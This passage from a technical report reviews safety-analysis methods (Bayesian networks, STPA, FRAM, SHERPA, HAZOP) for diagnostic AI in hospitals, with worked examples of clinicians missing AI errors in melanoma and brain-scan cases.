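The arrow from the AI's output to the final diagnosis represents clinicians changing their minds in response to the AI, and the two arrows from difficulty represent cases that are hard for both the clinician and the AI. Suppose that wrong advice again leads clinicians to abandon 35.4% of their correct answers, on easy and hard cases alike. When the AI is wrong, the clinician's error rate is then 25% + 0.354 × 75% ≈ 52% on easy cases and 67% + 0.354 × 33% ≈ 79% on hard ones. That makes about 93 wrong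 final diagnoses among the 180 easy AI errors and 252 among the 320 hard ones, for a total of 345.

The analyst can also work backwards from a wrong final diagnosis to the chance that the case was hard. Hard cases make up only 10% of all cases but 73% of the 345 wrong final diagnoses. If staff can recognise hard cases in advance, for example because the patient has had recent surgery, the hospital could send only those to a second reader instead of having every case read twice.

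*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) uses Bayesian networks to model people and automatic controls in chemical plants. The usual method in these plants multiplies the failure probabilities of successive layers of protection, with a typical value of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. A Bayesian network can use conditional probabilities instead, but Wen notes that these usually come from experts' knowledge. A variant called a credal network accepts a range for each probability instead of a single number, which at least shows how uncertain the result is.

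### Values from different tools and settings

Fault trees and Bayesian networks can therefore both represent dependence, but an analyst still needs to know how often clinicians are wrong when the AI is wrong. Experiments give very different answers:

| Task | Study | Final answer wrong when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills that the AI accepted | Lester and colleagues | 23% |
| Cancers that the AI missed on mammograms | Yan Chen and colleagues | 61% |
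| Melanoma or harmless mole | Chanda, Hauser and colleagues | 63% |
| Dermatology questions | Chanda and colleagues | 66% |
| Chest X-rays | Prinster and colleagues | 74–76% |
| Categories for mammograms | Dratsch and colleagues | 55–80% |

The melanoma figure comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), in which 116 clinicians diagnosed images of skin with AI. When the AI also explained its diagnosis, clinicians accepted 68% of its errors instead of 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results don't support the suggestion by Mercolli and colleagues that a hospital could lower its risk scores if a model's output is easier to interpret. The chest X-ray figures come from an RSNA press release. There, the type of explanation made little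 difference when the advice was wrong.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a counterexample. In one experiment, physicians stayed about as accurate as before when a language model gave them bad advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. An analyst who applied the dermatology study's figure of 35.4% to those physicians would have greatly overestimated how often they changed their minds.

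These studies differ in their tasks and kinds of AI error, so a hospital cannot safely use their figures in place of its own. How a hospital measures its own figure also matters. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed data on 50 readers and 180 mammograms and warned that common ways of assessing computer aids may miss cases where the aid makes decisions worse.

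### Measuring the value and keeping it current

A hospital that wanted to estimate how often its own clinicians catch the AI's errors, to within about 10 percentage points, would need a sample of roughly 100 such errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, that means about 2,000 cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and more if a few clinicians make most of the decisions. The hospital would also need the clinicians' answers without AI, to distinguish mistakes they would have made anyway on hard cases from mistakes the AI led them into.

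Planting AI errors in a study would reduce the number of cases needed, but might change how clinicians behave. Strigini and colleagues raise the same problem for trials with a much higher proportion of cancers than real screening.

The share of AI errors that clinicians miss can also change after the hospital has measured it, even if clinicians behave as before. Suppose a software update in the invented example removes all 180 AI errors on easy cases and none of the 320 on hard ones. The AI makes 36% fewer errors, but the number that clinicians miss falls by only 27%, from 345 to 252. The share they miss rises from 69% to 79%, because only the errors on hard cases are left. If the hospital kept using the old 69%, it would expect 221 missed errors instead of 252.

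Clinicians' attention and skill may also change, so a hospital would need to measure again after major updates and at intervals between them. Each round would need new cases so that staff don't recognise the errors.

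## Analysing clinician and AI as a control system with STPA

A hospital may know that its clinicians miss two-thirds of the AI's errors without knowing why. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's alternative to fault trees and FMEA, is a method for working out the reasons in advance. The analyst treats the clinician as a controller who acts on beliefs about the patient, then looks for ways those beliefs could be wrong or the actions mistimed.

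### Accidents as inadequate control

STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, which can have causes other than a broken part. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on the method, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the landing legs. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Such signals were normal for these sensors, but nobody had accounted for them in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

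Missing or misleading information also affects how people act. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots braked harder and for longer. Stronger pedals or more training would not have removed the cause, so the best solution was to add the movement to the simulator.

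Both examples involve a control loop. A controller takes actions that affect a process, gets feedback, and uses it to update a model of the process, which guides the next action. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, describes the loop between a physician and a patient. The physician acts by treating the patient and gets feedback from examinations, test results, records and what the patient says. Her model of the patient's condition also depends on her training and on earlier diagnoses.

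Harrington lists four things that a controller needs: a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of it. Diagnostic AI can interfere with the last two without malfunctioning. A clinician who looks at the AI's label instead of the patient observes less. If she thinks the label covers more than it does, her model is also wrong.

### The four steps

1. The analyst lists the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA has a stricter definition of a hazard than most methods: a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.
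2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down show control actions, and arrows pointing up show feedback.
3. For each control action, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, meaning situations in which the action would create a hazard. The controller might give the action when it is dangerous, fail to give it, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or not long enough.
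4. The analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe action might not have its intended effect.

Each entry has a label linking it to earlier entries, so a reader can trace a design requirement back to the loss it should prevent.

Leveson and Thomas warn against the common mistake of naming a cause, such as "operator is distracted", as a hazard, because an analyst who starts from one cause can easily overlook others. They also tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action in the analysis even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work. An STPA team therefore could not dismiss the AI's errors on the grounds that a radiologist reads every scan, though a healthcare FMEA team might.

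STPA doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. Analysts can rank them by the severity of the losses, but a scenario that happens every afternoon looks the same on the list as one that might never happen. A hospital that can't address them all needs other evidence to choose between them.

### What a human controller believes

France (2017) noted that basic STPA makes analysts consider how conditions lead to human error but offers no extensive guidance on why people behave as they do. France's extension of STPA, Engineering for Humans, came out of a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and General Motors on automated parking.

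*Engineering for Humans* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2016) divides the human controller into three parts: what the person believes, how they update those beliefs, and how they choose an action. The beliefs concern the current state of the process, how it behaves, and its environment. For each unsafe control action, the analyst looks for flaws in all three parts.

The extension is meant to help analysts understand why an unsafe action may have seemed appropriate at the time. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied it to the pilots of Air France flight 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, gives another example, in which a pilot raises the nose of an aircraft that is already flying slowly. The pilot believes that engine thrust is rising or will rise, and that the automatic throttle will "wake up" and add power. The cockpit displays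 don't give enough information to tell whether it will. Telling pilots to watch their airspeed would not correct that belief.

*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) refines how the analyst examines belief updates by dividing them into perception, comprehension and projection. A clinician might not notice that the AI's confidence is low, might notice it but misread it, or might understand it but fail to foresee that the AI will do badly on the next similar patient.

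Harrington adds the controller's goals and responsibilities, and provides a bank of prompts for analysts without human factors training. One prompt describes a controller who is supposed to verify information but skips the check to save time because errors are rare. This matches over-reliance on diagnostic AI almost exactly. But Harrington derived the prompts from research on human behaviour, and an analyst could not have worked them out from a control diagram. An STPA team without this knowledge can miss over-reliance, just as an FMEA team can.

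### A melanoma confirmed as benign

In an invented case, a nurse at a skin clinic photographs moles, and an AI labels each photograph "benign" or "suspicious". A dermatologist confirms a "benign" label from the list on her screen without examining the mole. The mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the patient goes home.

The analyst begins with a loss and a hazard, then turns the hazard around to get a safety constraint:

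- Loss L-1: A patient dies or is injured because treatment comes too late.
- Hazard H-1: A patient with a melanoma leaves the clinic's care without a biopsy or follow-up [L-1].
- Safety constraint: The clinic must give every patient with a melanoma a biopsy or follow-up [H-1].

A full analysis would also cover needless surgery. H-1 mentions neither the AI nor the dermatologist, so the analysis can include other causes, such as a lost photograph.

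The control structure might look like this:

```
Clinic managers
   ↓ appointment times, rules for using the AI
   ↑ patients seen per day, complaints
Dermatologist   ←   AI label: "benign" or "suspicious"
   ↓ examine, take biopsy, discharge
   ↑ appearance of the mole, patient's account, biopsy results
Patient
```

The AI's label enters the diagram from the side because it informs the dermatologist but has no authority over her. An analyst could instead draw the AI as a controller that issues diagnoses. Leveson and Thomas say that such choices usually make little difference, because an analyst who misses a problem when examining control actions should find it later when examining feedback.

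Even before the third step, the diagram shows that the dermatologist lacks feedback on some of her decisions. Biopsy results come back only for moles she decided to test. If she discharges a patient with a melanoma, the diagram includes no way for her to find out.

The analyst now takes the action "confirm 'benign' and discharge" and goes through the ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
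|---|---|
| Given | Dermatologist confirms "benign" when the mole is a melanoma [H-1] |
| Not given | Dermatologist does not confirm "benign" when the mole is harmless, and removes it [needless surgery] |
| Too early | Dermatologist confirms "benign" before examining a mole that is a melanoma [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because confirming takes a single click |

The "too early" entry describes what happened and the true state of the mole, but leaves out what the dermatologist thought. Leveson and Thomas would consider the entry "dermatologist confirms 'benign' because she trusts the AI" a mistake, because it includes one explanation before the analyst has looked for others.

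### From beliefs to a design requirement

In the fourth step, the analyst asks what the dermatologist could have believed that made it seem reasonable not to look:

| Belief | How she came to hold it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI hardly ever misses a melanoma | She has seen hundreds of correct labels and never hears about patients whose melanoma another clinic finds later | The clinic must trace melanomas that it discharged as benign and tell the dermatologist |
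| The AI assessed the whole mole | The label looks the same whether the photograph is complete or cuts off an edge | The software must not show "benign" for a mole it could not fully assess |
| The nurse would have mentioned anything odd | Nobody has decided whose job it is to examine the mole | The clinic must name who examines each mole |

The first row gives a complete loss scenario. The dermatologist confirms "benign" before examining a melanoma because she believes the AI hardly ever misses one. She believes this because she has never heard of a miss, since the clinic gets results only for moles it tests. A reminder to examine every mole would probably achieve little, because in her experience examining a mole the AI has labelled "benign" is a waste of time.

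Her decision could also be unsafe even if her beliefs are accurate. If appointments are short and the "confirm" button works before the patient has undressed, she may intend to look at the mole later and forget. The corresponding requirement is that a "benign" result must not become final until a clinician has examined the mole.

Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint too early. The clinic could meet this requirement by locking the button until the dermatologist has taken her own close-up image, or by having a second clinician examine the mole. With the locked button, she might take the image without really looking at it. The analyst would add "take close-up image" to the control structure and repeat the steps. The clinic would still have to test the new design, for example with melanomas deliberately labelled "benign", because the analysis can't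 show that dermatologists will look at the image.

The fourth step also covers safe decisions that are not fully carried out. The dermatologist may order a biopsy but the sample never reaches the laboratory, or may ask the patient to return in three months and nobody notices when the patient doesn't come.

### Controllers outside the consulting room

Managers and technical staff are controllers too. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to the US Department of Veterans Affairs' clinical decision support software. Unlike an image classifier, this software produces alerts and reminders from thousands of rules, but clinicians also have to decide whether to follow it.

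In one scenario, a clinician doesn't order a recommended test because earlier rule updates produced false alerts and she no longer trusts the system. In another, an alert about a dangerous drug interaction looks the same as trivial alerts, so the clinician overlooks it. Both are cases of under-reliance that begin with the design or maintenance of the software.

Much of the report concerns the three or four staff who managed all the rules. They usually learned that a rule was faulty from a clinician who chose to report it, and the log they needed to diagnose faults kept only 30 days of data. The department also had figures on how often clinicians overrode alerts, but no one was responsible for reviewing them. *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue* (2026) analyses such a team in the same way as it analyses a clinician. In its analysis, the team fails to install a new rule from the software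 company because it does not know the rule exists.

Thomas and colleagues recommend making someone formally responsible for the rules, including checking whether they still work as intended. A hospital with diagnostic AI could lack the same oversight if nobody reviews how often its radiologists accept the AI's advice and what happens to the patients.

It is unclear how much of this the method revealed. Thomas and colleagues say that many of their scenarios came from interviews with experts, who may already have known about the problems. The results of an STPA also depend on whom the analysts consult. For the neonatal sepsis warning system, Rismani and colleagues relied mainly on one published paper, after a preliminary meeting with the developer and a data scientist. Analysts can learn how the software works from such sources, but are unlikely to learn what clinicians on the ward come to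 believe about it.

### The analysis by Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp

Hagiwara and colleagues have published the most direct application of STPA to diagnostic AI, focusing on how clinicians interact with the software and its explanations. They set out to prevent four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, loss of the clinician's trust in the AI, and inaccurate diagnoses. They list five hazards:

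- The clinician relies too heavily on the AI (automation bias).
- The clinician is averse to the AI's advice (algorithm aversion).
- The AI's explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
- Communication between the clinician and the AI breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding does not match the AI's output.

The control structure has a human controller (the clinician), an automated controller (the AI), and a module that explains the AI's diagnoses. It includes five control actions: the AI gives a diagnosis, the clinician asks for clarification, the module explains the diagnosis, the clinician verifies it, and the clinician makes the final decision. The analysis leaves out poor data, faulty algorithms and imaging equipment.

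They derived 12 unsafe control actions from these five actions. In UCA-2, for example, the AI gives a wrong or misleading diagnosis, and in UCA-8 its explanation is incomplete or unclear. In UCA-10 the clinician does not adequately check the diagnosis, and in UCA-12 she disregards the AI's recommendation entirely. The dermatologist who confirmed "benign" without looking would fall under UCA-10.

They then wrote 22 loss scenarios. In one, an explanation is technically correct but doesn't fit the way the clinician thinks about the case, so she misinterprets it. They sorted the causes into algorithmic limitations, shortages of computing resources, gaps in interface design, and clinicians' trust. They prioritised the interface and trust because these directly affect how clinicians and AI interact.

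The analysis led to six design guidelines, which they built into a working prototype for diagnosing skin lesions:

| Guideline | Unsafe control actions addressed | Features in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| G1: Make explanations clear | UCA-7, 8, 9 | Structured panels, simple images, written summaries |
| G2: Show the AI's status and reliability | UCA-2, 3, 4 | Status indicators, confidence score |
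| G3: Offer further explanation on request | UCA-5, 6 | Explanation buttons, questions to the system |
| G4: Promote calibrated trust and reflection | UCA-10, 11, 12 | Prompts to reflect, reminders to verify |
| G5: Keep explanations consistent | UCA-8 | Score for agreement between explanation methods |
| G6: Limit mental workload | UCA-6, 10 | Clean layout, details shown in stages, patient information |

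A language model writes the summaries and suggests next steps. The links between guidelines and unsafe control actions let a hospital see what each feature is for and make omissions easy to spot. For instance, UCA-1 does not appear beside any guideline.

The prototype reminds the dermatologist to verify the diagnosis and prompts her to reflect on it, but she would not learn from either about melanomas she had missed. The control structure shows the patient and the treatment only as context, so it is easy to overlook that the clinician may never learn how a case turned out.

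### Automation bias as a starting assumption

Hagiwara and colleagues listed automation bias in the first step of their analysis, before drawing the control structure or looking for unsafe actions. The analysis therefore did not discover it, although they say it identified automation bias as a critical hazard. Automation bias reappears later as UCA-11, in which the clinician relies on the AI without checking its reasoning, and algorithm aversion reappears as UCA-12.

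The list also breaks the rules of the method. Harrington writes that hazards should never include decisions by individual controllers, and Leveson and Thomas include over-reliance among the reasons people's mental models may be wrong. In a standard STPA, the hazard would be something like H-1 in the melanoma case, and the analyst would have to find over-reliance in the fourth step. The melanoma case can't show that an analyst would find it, because the case starts with a dermatologist already known to have confirmed a label without looking.

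Naming automation bias as a hazard also produces a weak constraint, that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the AI. This leaves unclear how much reliance is too much and what anyone should build. A clinic can check compliance with a more specific constraint, such as requiring a clinician to examine every mole before discharge.

Hagiwara and colleagues admit that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but claim that their scenarios cover "the full space" of relevant failures between human and AI. Using STPA does not justify this claim, because Leveson and Thomas claim completeness only for the types of unsafe control action, and analysts still have to think of the situations and causes themselves. Without an FMEA or fault tree for comparison, Hagiwara and colleagues also cannot show that either method would have missed anything they found.

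### Agreement between explanations as a warning

The paper's most original proposal is to warn the clinician when explanation methods disagree. If two methods give different accounts of why the AI called a mole malignant, the prototype would prompt the clinician to look more closely. Hagiwara and colleagues tested the idea with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on 40 images of melanomas and harmless moles.

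They first compared two kinds of heat map. For each image, they kept only the areas that each method rated above a fixed level of importance and measured how far these areas overlapped:

Overlap = area highlighted on both maps ÷ area highlighted on at least one map

The result runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas, and the average was 0.13. Two maps that each highlight 100 squares and share 23 of them would score 23 ÷ 177 = 0.13.

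They also compared two methods that rate the importance of concepts, meaning features a person can recognise, such as an irregular border. Each method gives a list of numbers, one per concept, which the researchers compared by cosine similarity:

Similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are one method's ratings, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the other's. Two lists in the same proportions score 1. The average score was 0.70, but scores varied widely between images, and some were below 0.50.

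Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 or more as high agreement, which suggests a more reliable explanation, and 0.4 or less as low agreement, which can trigger a warning. They apply the same thresholds to both measures, although the two work differently. If one method rates border 3 and colour 1, and the other rates border 1 and colour 3, the methods rank the two concepts in opposite order, but their similarity is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, which counts as high agreement.

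### A warning on nearly every image

With an average overlap of 0.13 and a threshold of 0.4, the heat-map warning would appear on most images. The published variance, 0.01, makes it possible to estimate how many. Cantelli's inequality limits how many values can lie far above an average, whatever the shape of the distribution:

Share of images at 0.4 or above ≤ variance ÷ (variance + (0.4 − average)²) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.27²) ≈ 0.12

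The warning could therefore have been missing from at most about 12% of the images, so it would have appeared on at least 35 of the 40, or slightly fewer if rounding affected the published figures.

In the paper's example, the AI confidently calls an unusual mole a melanoma, but the heat maps' agreement score of 0.363 is "relatively low", which prompts the clinician to review the case. That score is actually nearly three times the average, and by the same inequality, no more than about one in six of the test images could have scored as high, so the example shows unusually high agreement.

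Clinicians would soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on nearly every image. A lower threshold for heat maps would reduce the number of warnings, but it would not ensure that they appeared on the right images. That would require agreement to be lower when the AI is wrong, and the paper does not compare agreement on correct and incorrect diagnoses. If AlexNet had misdiagnosed 8 of the 40 images, even a warning placed on 35 images at random would have appeared on about 7 of those 8.

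The researchers inspected images with low agreement and found that many had ambiguous or complex patterns, but they do not report whether such patterns were less common in the other images. For heat maps, much of the disagreement could be a side effect of using different methods, although the researchers argue that disagreement is more than that. Of their two methods, Grad-CAM tends to highlight broad patches and integrated gradients tends to pick out scattered points. If one map highlighted 20% of an image and the other highlighted 3%, all of it inside the first area, their overlap would be only 0.15 even though both highlighted the same place.

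The concept scores are more promising, since their average is well above the threshold and a low score would stand out. They would also need to be tested against the AI's actual errors, on far more than 40 images and with a newer model.

### The limits that the researchers state

Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They write that explanation methods can agree while all reflecting the same wrong or biased behaviour by the AI, and that disagreement does not mean the diagnosis is wrong, so they propose agreement as one signal among several. They add that their work on skin images may not apply to other areas of medicine, and that STPA requires detailed knowledge of the system and of clinical work, which differs between hospitals.

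The researchers evaluated the prototype with simulated scenarios and a retrospective analysis of explanations, but not with clinicians, so its effects on trust, workload and diagnoses are unknown. They recognise that the interface could create new hazards. A clinician might read the language model's short summary and skip the explanations behind it, or struggle to interpret a confidence score and an agreement score together. The researchers plan to study both problems with clinicians.

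The prompts to reflect may also achieve little. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, many physicians adopted wrong advice even though they had to rate citations, which takes more effort than the prompts require.

### What the analysis can still contribute

Despite these problems, the analysis covers over-reliance, under-reliance and misunderstood explanations in a single model, and treats explanations as part of what controls the clinician's decision. For example, an engineer who wants to remove the reminder to verify can see that it is there to prevent UCA-10, UCA-11 and UCA-12, and ask what would replace it.

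The same links can guide experiments. To test the reminder, researchers could give dermatologists a series of moles that includes a few melanomas labelled "benign", show the reminder to half of the dermatologists, and record how often each group confirms a label before examining the mole. They would also need to repeat the test after a few months of use, because dermatologists may heed the reminder at first but later dismiss it out of habit.

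## Methods that start from everyday clinical work

Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, the work that procedures and managers describe, from work-as-done, the work that staff actually do. For example, a diagram of a skin clinic might show a dermatologist examining every mole before she discharges the patient, because the clinic's rules require it. If she examines only the moles that look doubtful in the photograph, an analysis based on the diagram includes a safeguard that is often absent.

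The difference matters for diagnostic AI because hospitals usually count on a clinician to check the output. According to *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, a study of wound care, developers of medical technology often design for work-as-imagined. A developer who reads in a procedure that a radiologist reviews every result may not consider what the radiologist does when 20 scans are waiting.

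### How staff adapt rules and checks

In *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management*, McNab, Freestone and colleagues (2018) studied how Scottish services identify possible sepsis outside hospital. Nurses at NHS24, a telephone service, work with a triage algorithm. One said that new staff soon learn "it's only a guide". She no longer referred to it and instead had callers hold the phone near the patient so she could hear the breathing. It is unclear whether such changes helped. The urgency NHS24 assigned was not associated with whether a hospital later admitted the patient with suspected sepsis.

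Staff also adapt checks. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) examined an English intensive care unit where a second nurse should check each infusion before it starts. In practice, the nurses sometimes skipped the check or did it after the infusion had begun, and they often checked together instead of independently. The check was thorough when a trainee gave a high-risk drug, but it might be only a quick confirmation when an experienced nurse gave a low-risk one.

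The nurses did this partly because one policy barred them from leaving their own patient, while another required them to go and check a colleague's infusion. Checking together also let them discuss the patient and see how a colleague was coping. But each nurse recorded the check with a signature, which looks the same whether the nurse checked carefully or only glanced. A radiologist's click on "AI result reviewed" could hide the same differences.

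### FRAM

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to map work-as-done and trace how ordinary variation in it spreads. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel introduced it in 2004 to explain accidents and later broadened it to cover everyday work. The analyst divides the work into activities, which FRAM calls functions, and describes each by six aspects. For "read the scan", they might be:

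| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity or what it acts on | Scan opened from the worklist |
| Output | What the activity produces | Report |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | All the images have arrived |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | Viewing software, earlier scans, AI result |
| Control | What guides or monitors it | Reading protocol |
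| Time | Time limits that affect it | Number of scans waiting |

Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, list four steps:

1. The analyst identifies the activities, usually from interviews and observation.
2. For each one, the analyst describes how its output varies. It might be early, late or missing, or less precise than usual.
3. The analyst links the activities. The output of one can be the input, precondition, resource, control or time limit of another, so variation in the first can affect the second.
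4. The team decides how to monitor and manage the variation.

The full FRAM model contains every link that could matter. To study a particular situation, the analyst picks out the links active in it, a subset known as an instantiation.

"Resonance" is a metaphor from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can build up a large swing. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that in FRAM, resonance describes the interaction between activities.

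Researchers have already applied FRAM to diagnostic work that doesn't involve AI. *Evaluation of cardiovascular fall risk assessment and managment in Dutch fall clinics* used it to compare national guidelines with how clinics assess whether heart problems contribute to patients' falls.

### A late result on a busy evening

In an invented example, an emergency department sends brain scans to AI software and to a radiologist's worklist at the same time. The software flags scans that may show a bleed. A coordinator can move a patient up the list, for instance to avoid breaching a four-hour limit on waiting. One evening, a patient with a small bleed has a scan:

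| Activity | Usual | That evening | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software analyses the scan | Result after 4 minutes | Result after 12 minutes | Many scans arrived together; the specification allows 15 minutes |
| Coordinator orders the worklist | Radiologist opens the scan after 20 minutes | Radiologist opens it after 5 minutes | The patient had nearly reached the four-hour limit |
| Radiologist reads the scan | If there is no flag, she opens a panel to see whether the software has finished | She does not open the panel | She has twice the usual number of scans, and the panel is optional |

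The radiologist sees no flag, assumes the software found nothing, reads the scan quickly and reports no bleed. By the time the flag appears, the scan has left her list and the patient is on the way home.

Any one of these changes would have been harmless on its own. If the software had been slow but the coordinator had not moved the patient, the result would still have arrived eight minutes before she opened the scan. If the coordinator had moved the patient but the software had run at its usual speed, the result would have been ready with a minute to spare. On a quieter evening, she would have opened the panel and seen that the analysis was still running.

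An analyst could draw the three changes under an AND gate. If each affected one scan in 10 and they were independent, they would coincide on one scan in 1,000. But a crowded emergency department slows the software, pushes patients towards the four-hour limit and gives the radiologist more to read. If the three changes always happened together, they would coincide on one scan in 10. FRAM does not calculate how often the changes coincide, but tracing the links back from each activity would lead the analyst to crowding as the shared cause.

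The six aspects also show where practice differs from procedure. Suppose the procedure requires the AI to check each scan before the radiologist reads it, which makes the AI result a precondition. If the viewing software lets her open the scan at any time, the result is in practice only a resource, which she uses if it is available.

The hospital could make the AI result a true precondition by locking each scan until the result arrives. That would delay urgent patients whenever the software was slow, and staff might then bypass the lock. Showing "AI analysis pending" on the worklist would cause less delay, although a busy radiologist could overlook the message.

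### Error lists and guidewords

Other methods start from a list of ways a step or a piece of information can go wrong. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which David Embrey published in 1986, applies such a list to human tasks. The analyst breaks a task into small steps and classifies each as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each type has its own list of possible errors. For a check, these include omitting it, doing only part of it, doing it at the wrong time and checking the wrong thing. For each credible error, the analyst notes its consequences, whether a later step could correct it, its likelihood and seriousness, and a remedy.

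Chemical engineers developed the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team goes through a design and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "other than" and "late" to each flow. A flow can be information as well as liquid in a pipe. Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) adapts HAZOP to software, with guidewords for information that is missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Hagiwara and colleagues cite two earlier teams that used HAZOP to derive safety requirements for systems with AI.

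Applied to the same step, in which the radiologist uses the AI result to read a scan, the methods lead to different questions:

| Method | The analyst's question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| FRAM | How does this step vary, why, and what else does the variation affect? | She skips the status panel on busy evenings, which matters if the AI is also late |
| SHERPA | Which errors on the list for this type of step are credible? | Check omitted: she does not see whether the AI has finished |
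| HAZOP | What if the result is absent, late, incomplete or something other than intended? | Part of: the AI analysed only some of the images |
| SHARD | What if the software omits the result, sends it unprompted, mistimes it or gives a wrong value? | Wrong value: the AI reports "no bleed" when there is one |

A team can use the lists to quickly find the late result and the omitted check. The lists don't explain why a competent radiologist would omit the check, so the team might recommend more training when the problem is a busy evening. FRAM is better for explaining the omission, but a team using it could concentrate on timing and workload and never ask what happens if the AI marks the wrong patient's scan.

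SHARD classifies a wrong value as coarse if the recipient can detect it and subtle if not. For diagnostic AI, the same error can be either. An experienced radiologist may see at once that the AI has marked an ordinary bend in a vessel as an aneurysm, while a trainee may accept the finding. A SHARD team therefore has to decide who will read the scan before it can classify the error.

As with FMEA, these lists capture a skipped check more easily than a case where the AI's wrong answer sways a careful reader's judgement. The team can include misunderstandings more easily if it applies the guidewords to what the reader understands as well as to what the software sends. For example, "other than" could prompt the team to list "the reader interprets the suspicion score as a probability".

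### Three methods in intensive care

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project that applied FRAM, SHERPA and a hazard analysis based on NHS standards to the same clinical setting. The project studied automated drug infusion in intensive care, not diagnosis. The interviews mentioned earlier, about an AI-controlled infusion pump, were part of the same project.

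The infusion study by Furniss and colleagues was the project's FRAM analysis. The team held roughly monthly workshops over about nine months and built a model with 38 activities. The team found that nurses constantly had to reconcile conflicting demands. A patient might need 10 to 20 infusions at once, with too few lines into the body and some drugs that could not share a line. Nurses gave the most urgent drugs first and sometimes ran an infusion faster than normal to make room for the next. They might use an access point with early signs of infection if delaying the drug seemed worse.

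Nurses also sometimes gave drugs before a written prescription existed. If an infusion was about to run out and the doctors were busy, a nurse might continue it and get the prescription afterwards. An automated pump that worked only from written prescriptions could therefore stop an infusion that a nurse would have kept going. Someone who knew only the official procedure would have little reason to expect this.

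Furniss and colleagues deliberately left out the standard errors on SHERPA's list, such as doing the right action on the wrong object. They wanted to understand why nurses' work varied before judging whether the variation was good or bad, and thought a list of failures would distract them. Their FRAM results therefore provide little information about errors such as programming the correct dose into the wrong pump, for which an analyst would use SHERPA.

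This approach comes from Safety-II, a school of thought that studies how work usually succeeds. Its supporters contrast it with Safety-I, which they describe as finding and fixing what went wrong. *Safety III* (2026) disputes that description, pointing out that hospitals don't wait for a crisis before they introduce infection control. *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and Pickup, 2024) examines how analysts used SHERPA and FRAM on another hospital problem, patients who deteriorate after surgery. A hospital can use both methods without choosing between the two schools.

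The third analysis used an approach that Habli, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Development and piloting of a software tool to facilitate proactive hazard*, had developed for health software. They define a hazard by its clinical effect, so a power cut is not a hazard but a late diagnosis is. The analyst then places the hazard in context:

Hazard instance = hazard type × clinical setting × clinical step × system function

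The multiplication signs mean "combined with". For the busy evening, the entry would be a missed diagnosis, in emergency radiology, at the step "read the scan", involving the AI flag. The analyst rates how severe and how likely the harm is, first without new safeguards and then with them. Managers can use these ratings to rank hazards, which FRAM does not let them do. But Habli and colleagues found it difficult to identify hazards consistently in a pilot on electronic prescribing at three hospitals.

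The published results do not allow a full comparison of the three methods. The University of York presents one set of recommendations for the whole project and does not attribute them to particular methods. Its list of publications includes two papers with FRAM in the title and none that names SHERPA or the NHS approach. The recommendations include analysing hazards across the whole clinical pathway, designing for variation in how people work, and training clinicians so that they keep their core skills.

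### A Swedish hospital replaces its second reader

*Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (2025) covers diagnosis directly. Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm planned to have AI replace one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. Before it did, two engineering students who had no part in the plans asked ten staff what could go wrong, including radiologists, radiographers, an IT manager and a financial controller. In the group sessions, people wrote down their own ideas before anyone spoke, to avoid influencing each other. The students also interviewed two outside experts.

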